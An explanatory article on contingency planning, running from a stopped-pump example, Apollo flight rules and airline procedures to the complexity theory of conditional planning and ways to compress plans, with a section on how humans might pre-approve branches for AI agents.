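# Pre-approved contingency branches and conditional plans

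## What it means to approve a plan with its branches

A conditional plan contains instructions of the form "if this happens, do that". Approving the plan also approves these instructions, so the person or machine carrying it out can respond to a foreseen event without asking for further permission. Space agencies, airlines, power stations and armies use such plans, and some researchers now propose similar arrangements for AI systems that act on people's behalf.

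The approver authorises the plan, and the executor, which may be a person, team or machine, carries it out. A contingency branch is a conditional part of the plan, and its trigger is the observable condition that selects it.

### A stopped pump

An unattended pump has stopped. It needs an open valve and a good fuse to run, and nobody at the office can tell the condition of either. The site engineer, who knows the installation, will be out of reach all evening, so she sends a technician who does not know it well. He may find the valve open or shut and the fuse good or blown, which makes four possible starting states. Before she leaves, the engineer writes out and signs this plan:

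1. Look at the valve. If it is shut, open it.
2. Switch off the supply and test the fuse. If it is blown, fit the spare. Switch the supply back on.
3. Press start, check that the pump runs, and write down what you did.

| Valve | Fuse | What the technician ends up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Good | Presses start (a passing power cut had stopped the pump) |
| Open | Blown | Replaces the fuse, presses start |
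| Shut | Good | Opens the valve, presses start |
| Shut | Blown | Opens the valve, replaces the fuse, presses start |

The engineer is the approver, the technician is the executor, and the triggers are "the valve is shut" and "the fuse is blown". The engineer's one signature approves four courses of action, and she will learn which one the technician took only when she reads his note. Two branches cover all four states because each repair works regardless of the other part's condition. When repairs interfere with one another, plans can grow far faster.

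Now suppose the technician opens the control room, which contains the fuse box and the start button, and finds it knee-deep in water. None of the triggers concerns water, so no branch fits. But the water may have blown the fuse, which would make the second trigger true, and a technician who followed the plan exactly would wade in to change it. A trigger can come true in circumstances the approver never had in mind, and the technician has to notice the mismatch himself because nothing on the signed sheet will alert him to it.

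The plan lacks a default response, which is what the executor must do when no branch fits. The engineer could have added a fourth line telling the executor to touch nothing and ring the duty manager if they find anything else. She would be approving that line in advance like the others, but without knowing what sort of event it would apply to. Waiting can also do harm. If the pump keeps water out of the building, the flood gets deeper with every hour of delay. Stopping to wait is only one kind of default response, and others leave the executor more freedom.

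A plan's coverage is the share of the events that actually occur for which it has a fitting branch. The engineer's plan deals with all four states on her list, but its coverage can still be incomplete. Suppose the pump stops twenty times over the years, eighteen times because of the valve, the fuse or a power cut, once because of a flood and once because a bearing has seized. The plan has no branch for the flood or the bearing, so its coverage is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. The engineer cannot calculate this figure when she signs the plan, because it requires a log of real stoppages, which a new pump does not have.

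### What approval in advance buys, and what it costs

NASA's Apollo programme did this kind of planning on a large scale. Its flight mission rules were agreements among managers, astronauts, flight controllers and contractors about what to do when something went wrong in flight. Keyser (1974) explains in *Apollo Experience Report* that, wherever possible, it should be decided before launch who may act and what they should do, because failing to act for lack of clear authority can be as disastrous as taking the wrong action. For some decisions, controllers had time to respond but not to weigh the options.

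Besides the obvious gain in speed, approving a branch in advance gives people time to argue about it, and Keyser's account of one Apollo 11 rule shows how much they may need to. Mission planners found that for some landing sites the ground would lose telemetry (instrument readings) and tracking of the lunar module between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. The module's contractors proposed several remedies, but the spacecraft programme office refused to change hardware or software because of weight, schedule and cost. One remaining option was to turn the spacecraft so that its antenna pointed better. The crew did not want to commit to that before it had been tried in simulation, and thought voice contact alone would be safe enough. The flight controllers considered continuous telemetry mandatory and wrote their preliminary rule accordingly. After everyone had discussed how various failures would unfold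 without communications, the crew agreed to turn the spacecraft if necessary. The group then concluded from simulations that telemetry did not have to be constant, provided the ground had enough data for each decision to continue the descent.

Under the final rule, dated 16 May 1969, the crew would abort if telemetry failed between the start of the powered descent and a late point called low gate, and would continue to a landing if it failed after that point. The crew and the controllers each gave up part of their opening position in a discussion they could not have held during the descent.

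NASA also kept the rules in a controlled document, which the programme office and other management groups reviewed and could use to approve the operating policy for each mission. Anyone who later wanted to know why a crew had aborted could look up the rule and the organisations responsible for it. When controllers met a failure that no rule covered, they reasoned in flight by the same logic that had produced the rules. Keyser thought this worked but was second best, because it left little or no time to review, simulate and rewrite a response.

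Conceptual work on the rules began about two years before a new programme's first launch. Controllers and other specialists drafted the specific rules from about six months before each mission. Testing in simulation started about 90 days before launch, and rewriting continued until launch. Simulations often exposed rules that nobody could carry out because the data arrived too late or were not good enough. Changing a rule could force a change to the crew's procedures. Sometimes no rule could satisfy a constraint, and planners had to change the mission or how the spacecraft operated.

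Airlines use their procedures for years, so upkeep matters more to them than it did for a single Apollo flight. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists the minimum contents of a good procedure: its purpose, when to use it, who performs each step, how to perform it, and how to confirm that it has worked. The engineer's pump plan meets that standard reasonably well. But the FAA also says procedures may need revising for reasons that include new equipment, a changed operating environment, accidents and airline mergers, and it advises periodic reviews that include working pilots. Some revisions need an FAA inspector's acceptance or approval, and some need a statement from the manufacturer that it has no technical objection. An approval can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes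 the plan. For example, the pump plan would become wrong if somebody installed a fuse box that takes a different fuse.

### The forms such plans take

Flight rules, such as Apollo's, pair a failure and a mission phase with an action. They also set "go/no-go" points, at which controllers decide whether to commit the crew to the next phase. The airline counterpart is the non-normal checklist, a procedure for a fault or emergency that pilots find in a quick reference handbook or on a screen. Aircraft operators also use minimum equipment lists, which specify in advance which equipment may be inoperative when an aircraft departs. *Minimum Equipment Lists, Flight Rules and ... Past, Present and Future* groups these lists with flight rules as safety decisions made in advance, and presents human missions to Mars as their coming test. Ground teams direct and support work on the International Space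 Station in near real time, but a radio message to Mars can take about twenty minutes each way, so a crew there will often have to act before a reply can arrive.

Hospitals, utilities and public authorities use emergency playbooks, which assign roles and first steps for a type of incident, such as a flood or a cyberattack. These playbooks usually leave more to the judgement of those on the spot than a cockpit checklist does. In military planning, a branch is an option for changing course within the current operation if events turn out differently, and a sequel is a follow-on operation that depends on how the current one ends. A decision tree can show any such plan as a diagram in which each fork is a question about what the executor finds and each path ends in an action.

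### Why the question arises for AI systems

An AI system that books travel, writes software or runs equipment for someone is also an executor, and it will meet situations its instructions don't cover. Much of the older writing on AI risk assumed a single powerful agent with its own goals that plans internally and acts on its plans. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposed dividing the work. Generative models would produce many alternative plans, and separate systems would criticise and compare them. Task-oriented agents would then carry out the chosen plan step by step, within schedules and budgets, while independent monitors watched the results and prompted revisions. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) leaves the choice among plans to humans, advised by competing AI systems. The division is by role, so one very capable model could in principle fill several roles.

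This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust any one component very far. A system that only proposes plans cannot carry them out. Its plans must also make sense to the agents that will act on them, and Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. In *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, he adds that no single proposal or action should carry high stakes, so that the overall system can tolerate models that occasionally make serious mistakes.

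Someone still has to decide what an agent doing a bounded task may do when something unexpected happens. Limits on time and money restrict how much it can spend, but they are little help if it finds the control room flooded. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler answers that sensible plans always include plans for revising them, and that carrying them out in small steps gives overseers a chance to do so. That seems adequate for his examples of building a factory or developing a drug, where people can usually stop and think between steps. It is less convincing when the surprise comes in the middle of a step and delay does damage.

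One reader of the original post doubted that such an agency could decide quickly enough to defeat a hostile AI, or cheaply enough to be used commercially. Another replied that AI models could check plans against human preferences, so the system wouldn't have to wait for people. That would restore the speed, but it would weaken the human choice that Drexler puts at the centre of the design. If people approve branches beforehand, they still make the choice, and the agent can act at once in any situation they foresaw.

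When something happens that the plan's writers did not foresee, the main question is how much freedom the executor has. If it may devise its own response to any surprise, it becomes a planner, and safety then depends on its judgement, which separating the roles was meant to avoid. If it may do nothing outside its branches, it will stop often, sometimes at a bad moment. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same tension in the design of whole systems. It compares three approaches, including bounded services, and the choice among them involves trade-offs among autonomy, robustness and oversight.

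AI companies already write some of these decisions down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for how its models should behave, gives OpenAI's own instructions the most authority, followed by those of developers who build products on the models, then those of users. It also includes many default instructions, because OpenAI considers that working out each answer from broad principles would be impractical and would make the models less predictable. Flight rules rest on similar reasoning. If two of the highest-ranking principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. For less drastic doubts, OpenAI recommends asking clarifying questions, and gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a computer desktop and loses every file on it.

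Yet agents cannot ask about everything. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI expects them to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The technician also fills in a detail when he decides which spanner to use on the valve. But it is hard to tell a missing detail from a situation that the approver never considered. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) draw a similar line between closed worlds, where the problem largely comes with a way to check the result, and open ones, where it does not. They propose turning partly specified human purposes into documents or other artifacts that people can inspect and that bind what the agent does. The pump with its four states is roughly a closed world in this sense, but it stops being one when water comes in.

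Anyone asked to approve such a plan for a technician or an AI system therefore has to find out how many branches it needs, how good those branches are when someone has to use them, and what the executor will do when none of them fits.

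## What planning theory proves about finding conditional plans

The engineer could write her pump plan in a few minutes. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of computer science, build programs that write such plans. They have proved how hard the task can become as problems get larger.

### The problem stated exactly

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, give a compact form of the standard definition. A contingent planning problem has five parts, written ⟨P, A_act, A_sense, φ_I, G⟩:

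- P is a finite set of propositions, each true or false. A state says which of them are true.
- A_act contains the acting actions. Each has a precondition, which must hold before the executor performs it, and an effect, which holds afterwards. Everything else stays as it was.
- A_sense contains the sensing actions. They can have preconditions too, but they change nothing and only reveal whether certain propositions are true.
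- φ_I is a formula describing the starting states that the planner considers possible.
- G is the goal, a set of propositions that must be true at the end.

A contingent plan solves the problem if it reaches the goal from every starting state that φ_I allows. Like all guarantees in planning theory, this one holds only for the states and actions that somebody wrote down. φ_I does not allow the flooded control room, so the engineer's plan can meet the definition without having a branch for the flood.

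Three propositions are enough to describe the pump: the valve is open, the fuse is good, and the pump is running. The supply switch can be left out. The formula φ_I allows the four starting states already listed, all with the pump stopped. The goal is a running pump.

| Action | Kind | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the valve to open | Acting | None | The valve is open |
| Test the fuse | Sensing | None | Reveals whether the fuse is good |
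| Fit the spare | Acting | The fuse is blown | The fuse is good |
| Press start | Acting | The valve is open and the fuse is good | The pump is running |

The belief state is the set of states that the executor cannot yet rule out, and the technician begins with all four. He turns the valve handle to open. The valve is now open whether or not it was shut, so only two states remain, one with a good fuse and one with a blown fuse. He did not need to look at the valve first, although the signed plan told him to. This part of the plan is conformant, meaning that a fixed action works from every state in the belief state without any observation.

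Whether a plan needs branches depends partly on what the approver permits. The engineer has only one spare fuse and does not want it wasted, so the table allows the technician to fit it only if the old fuse has blown. The technician cannot tell whether it has without testing it, and the test splits the belief state in two. If the fuse is good, he presses start. If it has blown, he fits the spare, which brings him to the same state as the other branch, and then presses start. If the engineer had allowed him to change the fuse regardless, a fixed sequence would have been enough: open the valve, change the fuse, press start.

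A plan without branches is also easier to check. In *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature*, Chrpa and Karpas (2026) study plans that succeed even if outside events work against the agent. The advantages they list include that these plans are easier to understand and don't require the agent to sense anything during execution.

### Choosing actions and allowing for every result

A planning program can build the plan as a tree, which computer scientists call an AND-OR tree. The program needs only one action that works wherever it chooses what to do next, but it needs a continuation for every possible result wherever the result depends on the world, as it does after the fuse test. A chess player likewise needs only one good move of her own but must have a reply to each move her opponent could make.

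From the pump's starting belief state, the program can choose the valve or the fuse test, but not the start button, because the button's precondition fails in three of the four states. Turning the valve reveals nothing, so it has a single continuation. The fuse test has two, and both must end with the pump running. If either could not, the program would have to go back and try a different action at an earlier step.

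A plan also needs several continuations after an action with uncertain outcomes. The textbook chapter *Conditional planning* uses the example of a robot throwing a basketball. Nobody can describe the ball and the robot's hands exactly, so the model includes both a hit and a miss as possible outcomes, and the plan has to deal with each.

### The complexity ladder

Theorists measure the difficulty of a problem by the time or memory that its worst cases require as the description gets longer. Four classes matter here:

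- PSPACE: the memory needed grows polynomially, for example with the square of the description's length. The running time may grow much faster.
- EXP: the time needed grows exponentially, for example doubling with each added proposition.
- EXPSPACE: the memory needed grows exponentially.
- 2-EXP: the time needed grows doubly exponentially, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

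A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

Classical planning, with one known starting state and actions that always have the same result, is PSPACE-complete. If outcomes are uncertain but the executor can see everything, planning is EXP-complete. Conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete, as Haslum and Jonsson, in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, proved. The remaining case has uncertain outcomes and an executor who sees only part of the world. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, proved that it is 2-EXP-complete. His summary for problems with several possible starting states looks like this:

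| What the executor can observe | Every action has one outcome | Some actions have several outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Some things | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

The pump belongs in the bottom row on the left because the technician can observe some things and each of his actions has one outcome.

Hidden information makes planning harder because the planner has to reason about sets of possible states. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states. The pump's two unknowns give 4 states and 16 sets, while ten unknowns give 1,024 states and more than 10³⁰⁸ sets. Haslum and Jonsson use this count to limit the length of a conformant plan. If a plan produces the same set of possible states twice, the planner can cut the steps in between, so no conformant plan needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) steps, which is still a very weak limit.

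Theorists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time. They have proved it for EXP-complete problems, as Rintanen points out in *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*. So no algorithm can be fast on every planning problem with uncertain outcomes, even if the executor sees everything.

### What branching adds and what hidden state adds

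Rintanen's 2004 proofs translate the computations of Turing machines into planning problems. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. If planning problems can simulate every Turing machine with a certain amount of tape, planning is at least as hard as any problem those machines can solve.

Rintanen uses alternating machines to capture branching. At some steps, such a machine accepts only if every continuation accepts, and at others one accepting continuation is enough. An action with several outcomes simulates the first kind of step, and the planner's choice of action simulates the second. Alternating machines with a polynomial amount of tape solve exactly the problems in EXP, so branching raises the complexity of planning from PSPACE to EXP.

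Hidden state lets a short problem description simulate a machine with an exponentially long tape. The description has no room for all the cells, so Rintanen includes only one, the watched cell, and leaves open which cell it is. At each step, the plan must specify the symbol the machine is reading. If it gets a symbol wrong, it fails from a possible starting state in which that cell is the watched one. A valid plan must succeed from every starting state, so it must get every cell right. Hidden state therefore raises the complexity of planning from PSPACE to EXPSPACE, and adding branching raises it to 2-EXP.

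The pump problem's complexity class is one step lower because actions with a single outcome never create new possibilities, and each observation only divides the remaining states among the branches. No matter how the technician's plan branches, the belief states at a given stage contain at most four states in total.

### What the worst case leaves open

These theorems concern the hardest problems that fit each definition, and a particular pump, spacecraft or warehouse may be far easier. Haslum and Jonsson found restrictions that make conformant planning much less demanding. For example, the problem is in PSPACE if the plan can be only polynomially long, or if every proposition is either known or independent of all the others and the actions keep it that way. The pump starts out like this, since the technician can't infer anything about the fuse from the state of the valve.

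The theorems also concern only whether a plan exists. Rintanen's results do not cover the plan's cost, although he expects that many cost measures would make the problem no harder. The results also do not establish how large the plan has to be, which matters a lot if a person must read it.

Accepting some risk of failure can make it impossible to decide by algorithm whether a suitable plan exists. Suppose the executor can observe nothing and the approver wants a plan that succeeds with a probability of at least 95 percent. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a plan exists, a result that Rintanen credits to Madani, Hanks and Condon. The same holds if the executor can observe some things. If the plan must succeed with certainty, an algorithm can settle the question, because the exact probabilities no longer matter and the number of belief states is finite. The undecidability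 matters less in practice because an approver can limit how long the plan may run, and even an exponentially large limit makes the probabilistic question decidable.

### Algorithms and their guarantees

One family of algorithms searches through belief states. They start from the initial belief state, try actions and observations, and use a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, to decide where to look next. Given enough time and memory, an exhaustive search will find a plan if one exists, and the heuristic affects how soon. Shani's *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* applies this approach to problems with probabilities, where an algorithm runs repeated trial paths from the initial belief to the goal. More accurate heuristics can make the algorithm settle on a solution significantly faster.

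Another family of methods translates the problem into classical planning, for which fast programs already exist. The translation treats knowledge as part of the world. It has one proposition for "the fuse is good" and another for "the technician knows that the fuse is good", and testing the fuse changes what he knows. Haslum and Jonsson describe an early version of this doubling of propositions.

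A simple translation can lose information, however. Suppose the engineer knew that exactly one of the two parts was at fault. A technician who found the valve open could then infer that the fuse had blown. A record that marks each proposition separately as true, false or unknown cannot represent that connection, so a planner relying on it might miss a plan. Bonet, Formica and Ponte note in *Completeness of Online Planners for Partially Observable Deterministic Tasks* that the strong guarantees of recent planners cover only certain subclasses of tasks and are difficult to establish because they often depend on details of each planner.

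Planners also differ in what they guarantee when outcomes are uncertain. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) defines a strong policy as one that reaches the goal whatever the outcomes, and a weak policy as one that reaches it under at least some outcomes. Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting* includes an example of a policy that is weak but not strong. It unloads a container from a ship, parks it and delivers it from the first parking area, but has no instruction for what to do if the container ends up anywhere else.

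A program can find strong policies by working backwards from the goal. It starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds every state that has an action whose outcomes all lie in the set, until there are no more states to add. If the final set contains the starting state, a strong policy exists.

Suppose the pump's start button sometimes fails to catch. Pressing it may leave the pump stopped, so the stopped state never enters any of the sets and no strong policy exists. The obvious plan is to keep pressing. Theorists call this a strong cyclic plan, meaning that it may loop but the goal stays within reach from every state it can lead to. The guarantee that it eventually reaches the goal depends on a fairness assumption, which *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) states explicitly: if the executor repeats an action forever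 in the same state, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. This is reasonable for a die or a loose contact but false for a button with a broken wire, which the technician would keep pressing without ever starting the pump. An approver who signs a "retry until it works" branch is accepting this assumption, so it is sensible to limit the number of attempts.

Aminof and colleagues also compute best-effort policies, which exist for every problem. A typical one follows a strong policy where one exists and a weak policy where it doesn't. In states where the goal is out of reach, it may do anything, because best-effort policies are judged only by whether the executor reaches the goal. That would be a poor default for a real machine, which can still do damage after its task has failed.

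*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States* considers policies that must never enter a listed fail state. In his later paper, Rintanen treats the related goal of keeping a system in acceptable states indefinitely. His algorithm starts with all the acceptable states and removes those from which no action is certain to keep the system in the set. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the executor can stay safely within the states that remain. A safe hold, in which the executor stops and waits for instructions, needs such a set of states.

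### Planning everything first or replanning on the way

An offline planner works out the whole tree before anyone acts. An online planner assumes values for what it does not know, makes an ordinary plan, and follows it until an observation contradicts an assumption, then plans again. Ortiz (2000), in *Open-ended planning*, contrasts a cautious agent, which considers every contingency before acting, with a bold one, which makes assumptions whenever its information is incomplete. Somebody driving to the grocery store may assume the car has petrol and check later. If the assumption is right, planning for an empty tank would have been wasted work.

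Brafman and Shani (2012) credit the planner FF-Replan with making this approach popular. FF-Replan typically assumes the most likely outcomes, finds the shortest plan under them and replans if they don't occur. Conway, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *POrTAL*, show how this can go wrong with the example of a robot that must bring a cup to the kitchen. There is an 80 percent chance that the cup is on a desk and a 20 percent chance that it is already near the kitchen. FF-Replan generally sends the robot to the desk, then all the way back if the cup is not there. It would be better to check near the kitchen on the way. Their planner combines several assumption-based plans into a search tree and generally needs fewer steps than FF-Replan, especially when uncertainty is moderate.

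Two other online planners, the K-replanner and Brafman and Shani's SDR, also plan on assumptions, but Huang and colleagues explain that they verify every precondition before carrying out an action. If most of a pump's stoppages come from temporary power cuts, a technician following FF-Replan's approach would assume that the valve is open and the fuse good, and press start. A technician following the K-replanner or SDR could plan on the same assumption but would have to confirm both facts before pressing start. These checks waste a few minutes if a wrong press does nothing, but they are well worth the time if running the pump against a shut valve would destroy it.

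Even when every precondition is verified, online planning can still lead to a dead end, a state from which the executor can no longer reach the goal. For example, a van has fuel for one trip, and a parcel is at one of two depots. The driver assumes it is at the first, confirms that the tank is full and drives there. Every precondition held, but the parcel is at the other depot, which she can no longer reach. An offline planner would have to find a way to reach the goal in both cases, so it would reject this plan and look for one in which she telephones first. Huang and colleagues therefore list the absence of dead ends among the conditions for the K-replanner's and SDR's guarantees, along with correct initial beliefs and deterministic actions.

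Offline planners that build their policies by repeated replanning have a related weakness. Mokhtari, Sathya and colleagues (2021) found in *Safe-Planner* that these planners often fail on problems with many "misleading plans", which are short plans that succeed if all goes well but cannot be extended to cover the other outcomes. Because these plans are short, the planner is likely to find them again each time it replans.

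Replanning is usually better than planning every branch beforehand when mistakes are reversible, because a wrong assumption then wastes only time. The case for working out the branches beforehand is much stronger when mistakes are irreversible. An executor can also treat the two situations differently. Huang and colleagues' lunar robot acts on assumptions only where it could undo the result. They call an action irreversible if the robot cannot use reversible actions to return to the state before it. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) also takes into account the cost of returning.

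Planning ahead cannot avoid every dead end. Shtutland, Shmaryahu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Unavoidable deadends in deterministic partially observable contingent planning* that many real problems have no plan that reaches the goal from every possible starting state. The van example would be one of these if the driver had no telephone. A planner that insists on the traditional definition, which requires success from every starting state, would return nothing, although a plan that works in one case out of two may be worth having. In *Asking Human Help in Contingent Planning*, Andrés Franch adds requests for human help to the plan of a robot in this position. This restores the guarantee only if somebody is there to answer and can fix the problem.

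### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Strong planning with full observability is EXP-complete, yet current programs solve the standard test problems quickly. Aminof and colleagues compared their planner FONDANT with two leading planners, PR2 and FOND-SAT, with a 30-minute limit per problem. FONDANT solved all 213 problems that have a strong policy, while PR2 solved 204 and FOND-SAT 162. FONDANT's slowest solution took 12.2 seconds, although PR2 was faster on many of the small problems. On nine other problems, FONDANT proved within four seconds that no strong policy exists, which neither other planner managed. Such a proof would help an approver because it shows that the search should move on to plans that retry or accept some failures.

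The test set was somewhat artificial because Aminof and colleagues, apparently following earlier practice, removed some failure outcomes, such as a failed attempt to change a tyre. Removing that outcome raised the number of problems with a strong policy in that family from 3 to 12 out of 15. Such failures are common outside benchmarks, so the high scores are evidence of the programs' speed but little evidence of how often a strong policy would be available.

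Much of the recent work on hidden state uses partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, in which belief states include probabilities. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) introduces an offline method that uses random simulations to build a complete policy, which the executor can follow without further computation. The method handled larger problems than earlier offline solvers and was competitive with the best online planners. *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs* (2025) addresses problems closer to the pump, in which each action's effect is certain. It produces a finite-state controller, a set of numbered steps in which each observation determines the next step.

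Online planning remains attractive for large problems. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025), in which a language model helps write the model of the world, uses determinized replanning because it is computationally efficient at that scale. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) keeps complete trees for robots, with a branch for every contingency in the model, but only by assuming a finite list of explicit hypotheses about what the robot cannot see. It leaves trees that deliberately omit some contingencies to future work.

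## How fast branches multiply and how they are compressed

The engineer's pump plan needed only two branches, but most plans need more. If an executor makes 20 observations in a row, each with two possible results, and the plan gives every sequence of results its own branch, the tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 end points, or leaves. An approver who read one leaf a second without stopping would need about twelve days to read them all.

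### Counting faults and counting plans

Approvers often think in terms of faults. A machine with 100 components has 100 possible single faults, but components can also fail together:

| Faults at the same time | Combinations among 100 components | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 166,750 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 4,087,975 |

If a system has 100 possible faults, a manual with one page per entry needs 100 pages to cover the single faults and 4,950 to cover the pairs. There are about 10³⁰ combinations in all, so the approver has to decide how many simultaneous faults to plan for.

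*Scheduling with Contingent Resources and Tasks* (Rintanen, 2013) gives another reason for setting a limit. If planners judge a schedule by its worst case and allow any number of machines to fail at once, they must assume that all of them fail, which usually leaves nothing to schedule with. Rintanen therefore assumes some guarantee, for example that at least one of three machines is always available. Even with such guarantees, failures outside the scheduler's control make the problem harder, moving it from NP-complete (solutions are quick to check but apparently hard to find) to PSPACE-complete.

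A planning program has to choose among whole plans, and there are far more of those. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2012; first published in 2003) uses a standard example called the tiger problem. An agent stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door or listen. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the left or the right, and what it hears is correct 85 percent of the time.

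Let A be the number of actions, O the number of possible observations after each action, and T the number of steps. A full plan specifies one action for the first step, O actions for the second (one for each observation), O² for the third, and so on. That makes 1 + O + O² + … + O^(T−1) places to fill, which equals (O^T − 1)/(O − 1). Each place can hold any of the A actions, so the number of possible plans is

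A^((O^T − 1)/(O − 1)).

With three actions, two observations and four steps, a plan has 15 places to choose an action, so there are 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 possible plans. A fifth step raises these numbers to 31 places and about 618 trillion plans. The plan the program picks has only 31 entries, so a plan can be very hard to find and still easy to read. An approver mainly cares about the size of the finished plan, and there are several ways to reduce it.

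### Merging branches and listing states

Different branches often lead to the same situation, and a planner can then join them. In the tiger problem, a sound from the left cancels a sound from the right, so the agent's belief depends only on how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. After listening 20 times, the agent could have heard any of 1,048,576 sequences of sounds, but these lead to only 21 possible belief states. The two fuse branches of the pump plan also merge before the technician presses start.

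After branches merge, the instructions can no longer depend on which branch the executor took. This is harmless if the description of the situation includes everything that will matter later. For example, if the technician has to restart two pumps and has one spare fuse for both, he may or may not still have the spare once the first pump is running. If the planner's description omits the spare, the planner would merge these two cases, and the plan could then fail at the second pump.

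A table that gives an action for each state ignores history, so its size depends on the number of states and not on the number of routes to them. This shrinks the plan a lot for a lift with ten floors, but much less for a machine whose state consists of many separate facts, because 20 true-or-false facts give 1,048,576 states. If the executor cannot tell which state it is in, the table needs a row for each belief state, and there are far more belief states than states. Engineers can shrink a large table by approximating it, as they have done for aircraft collision avoidance, but then they have to check the approximation too.

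### Rules and their exceptions

If a machine has 20 parts that can fail in any combination, a table with one row for each combination would have 1,048,576 rows. If the remedy for each part works regardless of the others, 20 rules of the form "if this part has failed, replace it" give the same instructions. A single rule can also cover many faults, as in reactor procedures that tell operators how to respond when a vital quantity is out of range, whatever the cause.

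The saving shrinks when remedies interact. Suppose one rule is to cut the main supply if the motor overheats, and another is to keep the drain pump running if the basement floods. The pump runs off the main supply, so the technician cannot follow both rules when both faults occur, and the list needs an exception for that pair. Twenty faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If every pair needs its own exception, the list grows to 210 entries, and if every triple does too, it grows to 1,350. If every combination needs its own response, the list is no shorter than a full set of branches.

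Checking the rules may take more work than writing them. Somebody has to consider all 190 pairs of remedies to confirm that no two conflict. The finished sheet has 20 lines whether or not anybody does this, so an approver cannot tell from reading it if the pairs were checked.

### Programs that test what the executor knows

A plan can be shorter still if its conditions refer to what the executor knows. Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, give an example with three components. The program has the same two instructions for each component:

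- If you don't know whether it works, test it.
- If you know that it does not work, repair it.

Suppose the executor knows at the start that component 1 works exactly when components 2 and 3 both work, and that at least one of those two is broken. It can infer that component 1 is broken and repair it without a test. Then it tests component 2. If component 2 works, component 3 must be broken, and the executor repairs it without a test. If component 2 is broken, the executor repairs it and then has to test component 3, which may or may not work.

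An ordinary branching plan has to spell out these inferences. It repairs 1 and tests 2. If 2 works, it repairs 3; otherwise it repairs 2, tests 3 and repairs 3 if necessary. The plan also depends on this particular starting information, whereas Zanuttini and Lang's program adapts to whatever the executor knows. Each extra component adds two instructions to the program but may add many branches to the ordinary plan.

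Lang and Zanuttini proved that the saving can be exponential. One proof uses a program whose length grows only polynomially with a number n, but which runs for 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 steps before it stops. An ordinary plan of similar length cannot run for that long and then stop. Its executor can be in at most 2ⁿ states at each point in the plan, so it would return to an earlier state and position long before the end and loop forever. Such a program is impractical, but the proof shows that no general method can turn short programs into short ordinary plans.

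The program takes more work to run, because the executor has to work out what it knows before each decision. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains* (Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with minesweeper, a computer game in which a player uses clues about how many mines neighbour each square to clear a board of hidden mines. The paper's program repeats one instruction for every square: if you know that there is no mine here, click on it. The program is short, but a player who follows it must still do all the reasoning that makes the game difficult.

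To make each decision, a machine calls a solver for logical puzzles a modest number of times. Zanuttini and colleagues consider this reasonable for many uses because such solvers are now very fast. The machine can also unfold the program into an ordinary plan before it starts. But a tired technician executing the program could easily miss that component 3 must be broken, and nothing in the program would correct him.

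The shortest policy is the planning problem itself, given to an executor that has a planner. Running this policy is as hard as planning. An approver who signed it would be approving a goal and a list of permitted actions, but no particular course of action.

### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s, researchers argued about whether a robot could have a response prepared for every situation. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a program build a plan of such responses automatically from a goal alone, without assuming any particular starting state. The environment would determine which part of the plan the robot carried out at each moment.

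His test case was a robot stacking blocks near a mischievous baby. *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, a patent on this kind of planning, describes how the baby can flatten towers, snatch blocks from the robot's hand and throw them at it, while the robot is not allowed to touch the baby or snatch anything back. A plan based on predicting a fixed course of events is of little use here.

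Two years later, Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, replied that such plans would usually be far too large to store. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can perform immediately, so that "stop and think" does not count as an action. His argument compares the number of plans with the number of circuits that could store them. In the simplest case, where the robot only decides whether to act, it goes like this:

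1. A robot with n on-off sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. It needs a yes or a no for each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different universal plans.
2. A circuit consists of g gates, each with two inputs. There are 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any of the g gates or n sensors.
3. There are therefore at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1) circuits with g gates, counting one more connection for the output.
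4. For every plan to have its own circuit, there must be at least as many circuits as plans. The number of gates must then grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ.

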